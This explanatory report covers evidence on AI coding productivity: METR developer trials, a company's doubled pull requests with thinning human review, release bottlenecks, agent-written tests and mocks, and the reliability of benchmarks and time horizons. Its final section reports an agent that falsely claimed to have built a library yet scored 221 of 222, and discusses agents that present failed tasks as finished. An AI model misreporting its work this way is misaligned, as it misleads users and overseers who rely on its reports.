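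METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

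If developers keep some tasks out of a trial, the trial can miss most of the time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI cuts six of them to nine hours each and the other four to two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If the developer keeps those four out of the trial, the researchers measure a saving of only 10%.

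*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this in METR's data. AI reduced completion time by about 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. Developers probably expected even larger savings on the tasks they held back from the experiment.

Another problem was that developers working with several agents at once often did something else while an agent was busy, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the new data suggest a "material acceleration", but the full update calls them very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown.

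### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

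AI probably didn't cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month. They estimated a gain of 46% at the level of use reached by April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average gains since adoption of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

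Splitting work into smaller pieces to meet the public target doesn't explain the rise, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, with no limit on spending and many new codebases. AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance.

Reviewers had to handle the extra work. The company's monthly pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The company coped mainly through automated review.

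| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Humans approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. A merged pull request was therefore weaker evidence in 2026 than in 2024 that a person had examined the code.

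Human review has become less common elsewhere too, though perhaps not only because of AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Humans reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traces of AI than of other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for much of it.

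### What a revert reveals

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. They should have become more common if hurried reviews had let many bad changes through. The share doesn't show how often developers undid AI-written changes, because He and colleagues counted the reverts and not the changes they undid.

The share can also fall while the number of reverts rises. The researchers estimate that with AI, reverts per developer grew 1.4-fold and all pull requests per developer grew 1.8-fold. If 2 in every 100 pull requests had been reverts before, there would now be 2.8 in every 180, so the share would have fallen from 2% to 1.6%.

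A revert usually means that a change caused a problem soon and clearly enough for someone to trace it and undo the change. The lack of a revert is much weaker evidence that a change was sound, because the team may have fixed a fault with another change, or nobody may have noticed it. Code that works but is hard to maintain is seldom reverted.

So the researchers also looked for bug fixes by the same developer in the same codebase. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix than after other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been generally busier. These results are fair evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't rule out a slower decline. The study also didn't include the company's data on failures in use.

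### From code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers through to releases. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the percentage increase in activity about half a year after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, supervised agents work alongside the developer, and autonomous agents take a whole task and return a finished change.

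| Measure | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228.2 | 741.3 | 658.3 | 1,627.8 |
| Commits | 35.9 | 109.1 | 33.6 | 178.6 |
| Pull requests | 11.0 | 65.5 | 71.8 | 148.3 |
| Projects worked on | 13.6 | 25.5 | 13.8 | 52.9 |
| Releases | 10.2 | 20.3 | not measured | 30.5 |

In the study's best-known result, coding activity, measured in commits, rose by about 180%, while releases rose by only 30%. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because only the commit figure includes autonomous agents. Without them, commits rose by 145%, still almost five times the rise in releases.

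The totals also add up effects on different groups of developers, some of whom adopted their tool in 2022 and others in 2025. And people may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. Developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI, were still making 23% more commits six months later.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which software passes through stages, from lines of code to files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage needs some human work, such as reviewing a change or deciding whether a product is ready. Suppose output at one stage grows by a factor *G*, and people do no extra work at the next. Output there grows by a factor *H*:

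$$H=\left[\theta G^{\rho}+(1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here *θ* measures how strongly a stage's output depends on what it receives from the stage before, and *σ* measures how easily extra input can replace human work. The researchers fitted both to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines. The best values were *θ* = 0.75 and *σ* = 0.25, which make *ρ* equal to −3. The formula then becomes

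$$\frac{1}{H^{3}}=\frac{0.75}{G^{3}}+0.25$$

Autocomplete raised the number of lines by 228%, so *G* starts at 3.28. The formula, applied stage by stage, predicts 54% more files, 30% more commits and 9% more releases. The measured increases were 51%, 36% and 10%.

*H* can't exceed 1.59, however large *G* becomes, because the 0.25 for human work remains. Even unlimited free code would raise releases by only about 9% in this model. Supervised agents raised them by more than that, 20%, which the researchers attribute to the agents' help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The bottleneck could therefore ease as agents take on more work after coding.

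The close fit is only modest evidence for the explanation, since the researchers chose two values to match five results. The number of releases is also a crude measure of output, because a project that releases monthly can double the improvements in each release without changing the count.

In Eastwood's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer suggests smaller teams and moving people to the end of the process, where they would merge, release and maintain software. That fits the evidence from the company He and colleagues studied, where writing more code mostly created more to review.

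### More apps, but no more use

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people use the extra software. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled between 2023 and 2026. But the total use of each month's new apps and extensions over their first three months didn't rise in any store where the researchers could measure it. They measured use by downloads for Google Play and Chrome, and by the number of ratings for Apple. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

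The new apps may be worse, or people may have no more time than before to find and try them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also cover all new apps, whether or not AI helped to write them, and leave out software that companies build for their own use and most improvements to existing programs. For instance, the Rust version of Bun reached many users inside Claude Code without adding an app to any store.

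### The tests that agents leave behind

Agents' pull requests often include tests, which a project may then run for years. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, compared merged pull requests from the same 391 Java projects, 18,375 that showed traces of an agent and 95,759 that didn't. In a typical project, 55.0% of the agents' pull requests changed test code, compared with 45.8% of human ones of the same size.

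Agents added tests more often but changed or deleted old ones less often. This could become a problem when a program's behaviour changes, because an old test may still pass without checking the new behaviour. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark in which three coding agents did worst on this kind of test. The agents looked for failures to repair, and an outdated test that still passes doesn't produce a failure.

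The agents' new tests looked much like human ones. 6.4% of the agents' tests contained no check of their own, compared with 10.6% of human tests, although some of these tests may have called a separate function that did the checking. In the 95 projects where the researchers could run the tests, the test suites executed 51.3% of the new lines in agents' pull requests and 48.1% in human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. These percentages measure only how much of the new code ran, and a test can run a faulty line without checking its result.

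Mocking gives a test another way to miss a fault. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a database or a payment service, and returns prepared answers. Suppose a payroll program asks a time clock how long someone worked and expects the answer in minutes. A simplified test might be:

`clock.shift_length = Mock(return_value=90)`

`assert pay(clock, hourly_rate=40) == 60`

The mock clock reports 90 minutes, and the program correctly calculates a wage of $60. But the real clock reports seconds, so for the same shift it returns 5,400 and the program pays $3,600. The test still passes because it never uses the real clock. An agent that writes both the program and the test can easily make this mistake. A mock that was right at first can also become wrong when someone changes the real component.

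Mocks are often sensible, for example to keep a test from charging a real credit card, but agents may use them where the real component would do. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) analysed over 1.2 million commits from 2025 in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of agent commits added a mock, compared with 26% of other commits.

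The difference in mocking was small within projects where agents were very active and negligible where they were less active, so much of the overall difference may come from which projects use agents. Milanese and colleagues detected no difference in Java, though their estimate is imprecise. Neither study judged whether each mock was necessary. The evidence that agents mock too much is therefore weak, but any project with many mocks also needs some tests that run the real components together.

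### From the benchmark to the field

Benchmark scores can rise sharply while releases barely increase, even if the benchmark is perfectly accurate. Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and its reviewers can handle 24. A better agent lets the team write 60 changes a week, all of them correct. The team can still merge only 24, an increase of 20%.

Output can also rise because more people use the models, or use them more, even if the models don't improve. At He and colleagues' company, use of AI grew rapidly just as stronger models appeared. The researchers looked for a jump in output after each new model's release. As a check, they also looked for one in August 2025, when no new model came out, and found an effect as large as those after the releases. So they can't tell from their data how much of the gain came from better models.

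Demirer and colleagues found clearer evidence that models mattered. Among developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the gain in commits fell and then levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were the leading versions, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out. Gradual learning wouldn't easily explain that pattern, although the developers were gaining experience throughout.

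Developers also choose which tasks to give an agent and which to do themselves, whereas a benchmark gives every model the same tasks. Milanese and colleagues show how this choice can mislead comparisons. Within a typical project, agents' pull requests changed tests more often than human ones, by nine percentage points. When they pooled all the projects, the difference almost vanished (60.1% against 59.4%), mainly because developers used agents more in projects that did less testing.

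Evidence that a benchmark is wrong has to come from its own tasks, as it did when OpenAI's auditors found unfair tests and when maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests. To learn whether higher scores predict more useful work, researchers could randomly assign models with different scores to comparable developers, keeping the tasks and the amount of review the same.

METR is considering giving developers fixed tasks, so that they can't hold any back, or having each developer use AI for all tasks or for none. The second design would probably lead more people to refuse to take part, and it would be less likely to detect a real effect. Both designs compare working with AI to working without it, so neither would measure how much a better-scoring model adds.

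## What does a coding score say about a model as a whole?

A coding score reflects the set-up and a fair amount of luck as well as the model. Leaderboards usually put a model's name next to a single number, so readers tend to treat the number as a property of the model, or even as a measure of its intelligence. Skill at tasks that a program can grade may also not carry over to tasks that it can't.

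### The model and its set-up

Besides the harness, an evaluator has to choose a limit on time or tokens and, for many models, an effort setting that controls how much the model reasons before acting. An agent that reaches the limit fails the task, even if it was close to a solution. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's staff try each new model on a small set of practice tasks, pick a suitable harness and fix faults unrelated to the model's ability. After the main runs, they check whether the model had enough tokens. An evaluator who skipped these steps could get a lower score from the same model.

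In January 2026, METR published results for five models that had each attempted the same tasks in two harnesses. One was METR's own system, Vivaria, and the other used Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute developed. The table gives each model's 50% time horizon, measured in human working time.

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | −35% |
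| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | +5% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | +34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | −7% |

The models rank in the same order in both harnesses, Vivaria and Inspect. When METR compared the results task by task, only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in one harness than in the other. Even those differences may depend on the tasks, because on a newer set o3's time horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect.

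The evaluators behind both harnesses wanted every model to do well. Scores differ more when harnesses have different purposes. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 lost nine points in Cursor's strict harness.

### How luck affects a ranking

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each and solves 54. If the tasks are a random sample of some kind of work, the usual 95% margin of error for its success rate on that work is

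$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.54\times0.46}{100}}\approx 0.098$$

or about 10 percentage points either way. The agent's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 64%.

Suppose four models score 54%, 51%, 49% and 46%. If each model had its own random sample of tasks, the margin of error for the difference between two of them would be about 14 points, so the test could not reliably separate even the first from the last. If the top two models' true rates were 54% and 51%, the weaker one would still score higher about 31% of the time.

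Giving every model the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because only the tasks on which the models disagree affect it. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the leader solves 10 that the runner-up fails, and the runner-up solves 7 that the leader fails. If the two models were equally good, those 17 tasks would split at least this unevenly about 63% of the time, so the three-point lead is still no evidence that one model is better. At that rate of disagreement, a three-point lead would exceed the margin of error with roughly 720 shared tasks, compared with about 2,100 tasks per model if each had its own sample.

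Rerunning the same tasks helps less than one might expect. METR found that, on tasks near the limit of its ability, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it has an even chance on each of the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50%, and the margins are as follows.

| Design | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 100 tasks, one run each | 9.8 points |
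| 100 tasks, six runs each | 8.3 points |
| 600 tasks, one run each | 4.0 points |

Six runs per task remove most of the luck within each task, but they can't show whether the 100 tasks were unusually easy or hard for this model. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found the same pattern across METR's data. All of a model's runs on a task agreed in 83% of cases, compared with the about 60% expected if repeated runs were independent.

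These calculations also assume that correct solutions pass the tests and incorrect ones fail. Unfair or weak tests can shift a score by more than the margin of error, and adding tasks of the same quality doesn't correct that.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

A score of 54% on one benchmark can't be compared with 54% on another, because one benchmark's tasks may be much harder. METR's time horizon is meant to solve this by expressing difficulty in hours of human work.

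For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

A higher *α* means a more capable agent, and a higher *β* means that its success rate falls more steeply as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the left side is zero, so the horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. If an agent has an *α* of 3.6 and a *β* of 0.6, with *t* in minutes, its horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. The curve predicts that this agent will complete 77% of 16-minute tasks and 23% of tasks that take a little over four hours. Its 80% horizon is 13 minutes.

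METR also publishes 80% horizons, which come from the same fitted curve as its 50% horizons. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks independently. METR explained in a January 2026 note that an agent that gets better at very long tasks can have a lower 80% horizon as a result, because those successes flatten the whole curve.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's professionals start without knowing the code, so its two-hour tasks are closer to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in that time, and a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

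Time-horizon estimates become unreliable for the strongest models, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. By early 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the number literally. By May, METR was warning that the suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

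### Why a tenfold gain can mean different things

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for an AI model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this using METR's results for 26 models. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to human time.

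Nguyen and Fithian found that the link between how long a task takes people and how difficult it is for models nearly disappears between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for the models than tasks that take three minutes. In an invented example, a three-minute task has a difficulty of 4.0, a 30-minute task 4.5 and a five-hour task 7.5. A model completes half the tasks whose difficulty equals its ability, so raising its ability from 4.0 to 4.5 extends its horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) from 3 minutes to 30. Extending the horizon from 30 minutes to five hours requires an improvement six times as large. Nguyen and Fithian also conclude from the real data that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

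The correction mainly affects six older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart. When they plotted each model's estimated ability without converting it to human time, they could rescale the result to match METR's chart almost exactly. The chart may therefore represent progress on these tasks well even where its horizons in minutes are wrong.

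*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's method with one that assumes success declines differently as mathematics problems get longer. The two methods ranked the models similarly and gave time horizons of the same order of magnitude.

The exact figures are less stable. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. In March 2026, METR also corrected a modelling mistake. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older ones less.

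Forecasts are even less reliable. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four reasonable growth curves to the data. All four fit about equally well and gave similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differed widely. The data are good evidence of rapid growth so far and of large differences between models, but they can't reliably predict when a model will reach a particular horizon.

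### METR's longer tasks

METR published results from a new task suite on November 20, 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models' time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. Public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours, or three to four working days, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

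In January, Cotra guessed that the leading horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. The new figure is slightly above her guess, but it comes from different tasks, so it doesn't cleanly test the forecast. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If experts systematically overestimate how long a person would need, the reported horizons are too long, even if the grading is perfect.

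The next tenfold gain might also mean something different from the last one. Nguyen and Fithian point out that longer tasks might not follow the pattern of the existing ones. Difficulty could level off again at some length, and a small improvement would then take the horizon from days to weeks. It could also rise steeply, so that real progress would hardly show on the chart.

### Tasks that need judgement

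The new report also covers work that no program can grade. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. The designer gets no quick feedback. A bad evaluation can run without errors and produce neat numbers that don't measure what the evaluation was meant to measure, as with several of the benchmarks described earlier.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also says that Claude Opus 5.5 and other recent models reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". These statements are hard to reconcile unless a design can meet METR's minimum standard and still not be worth using. Either way, the designs have improved. Models did worse than people at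 another task, scoring philosophical arguments.

There are too few tasks of this kind to establish a trend. METR's staff also know a great deal about what their own research needs, which puts any outsider at a disadvantage. A fairer comparison would mix the models' designs with designs by capable people outside METR and hide who made each one. Models might still do worse, but some of what looks like poor judgement could be missing knowledge.

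OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) found another kind of unevenness in how agents perform on the company's own research work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, which means running a finished model. So a high coding score doesn't even guarantee success at every kind of coding.

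A success rate of 46% on these tasks suggests a 50% horizon of no more than a few hours, far below the 27 hours on METR's new suite. Some of this gap may arise because METR's task times are for newcomers. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher three hours could take a newcomer a day or more.

Naam (2026), an investor, finds a much larger gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Naam puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for work inside OpenAI and nine minutes for work inside Google, whereas estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Naam is surely right that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to grade them.

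The size of the gap is less certain. Naam extrapolated the longer horizons from other benchmark scores, and METR did not measure them for those models. Critics have also said that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If one request in four can't be done as written, no agent can reach the 80% threshold at any task length. METR's tasks, in contrast, are meant to be self-contained and well specified.

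### Does coding ability carry over?

There are good reasons to expect a strong coding model to do well in other domains. METR's example of a typical multi-hour coding task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This requires planning, keeping track of failed attempts and revising a theory, which are also useful in law or biology. METR has also found similar exponential trends in time horizons in other domains, although the horizons differ widely in length.

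A critic writing on Transformer, an AI news site, doubts that the similar trends prove much. Many of the human times in those other domains are also guesses, the tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train hard for all of these benchmarks. Measurements that share the same faults can agree and still be wrong.

High correlations between benchmarks can also mislead, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. Here are invented scores for six models on a coding test and a legal test.

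| Year of release | Model | Coding | Legal work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A | 20% | 35% |
| 2024 | B | 30% | 25% |
| 2025 | C | 50% | 65% |
| 2025 | D | 60% | 55% |
| 2026 | E | 80% | 95% |
| 2026 | F | 90% | 85% |

The correlation between the coding and legal tests is 0.92, close to the maximum of 1. Yet of each year's two models, the better coder is worse at legal work. A law firm choosing between E and F by coding score would pick the wrong model. A correlation is useful to a buyer only if it holds among models available at the same time.

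Training is one reason coding might improve faster than a model's other abilities. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This requires a quick and reliable way to check each attempt. Test suites can check code within minutes, but it takes longer to tell whether a research direction was worth choosing.

Epoch AI found signs of this when it examined whether AI progress had sped up. The three measures that showed acceleration were mostly about programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and where AI companies have concentrated their training. WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems that models face without external tools, did not show the same acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that AI companies have focused less on that set-up in training, but notes that it has too little early data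 to be confident.

Measuring difficulty in human hours works less well outside software. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success in video understanding, and that Mertens and colleagues found human time had low predictive power across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A 27-hour horizon in coding therefore can't be converted into an equivalent number of hours of legal or medical work.

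On this evidence, a large difference in coding scores, such as 20% against 80%, probably reflects a difference in general ability, because models that far apart usually come from different generations. A difference of a few points between current rivals is weak evidence of which is better at tasks other than coding.

### What the tests never read

A test suite runs the code but doesn't check the agent's report to the user on what it did. In Microsoft's data-table experiment, an agent that falsely claimed to have built a reusable library still scored 221 out of 222. An agent that fails a task scores zero whether it admits it couldn't finish or claims the job is complete.

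An agent that admits its failures can be better to work with than one that scores higher but doesn't. Suppose two agents each attempt 100 tasks. The first always reports success, while the second admits most of its failures.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 80 | 75 |
| Failures it admits | 0 of 20 | 20 of 25 |
| Tasks it reports as finished | 100 | 80 |
| Share of those that really work | 80% | 94% |

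Suppose one agent solves 80 of 100 tasks but doesn't report its failures, while another solves 75 and tells its user about 20 of its 25 failures. The first agent scores five points higher on a leaderboard, but its user has to check all 100 results to find the 20 that are wrong. Evaluators could measure this difference with little extra work by comparing each agent's closing message with the hidden test results.

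Most coding benchmarks don't let the agent ask anyone questions. When a request is ambiguous, an agent that stops to ask a sensible question fails, while one that guesses correctly passes. One version of ImpossibleBench is an exception because it let agents ask for a human. An ordinary pass rate also doesn't measure whether the agent keeps a customer's data private or explains its work so that a colleague can take it over.
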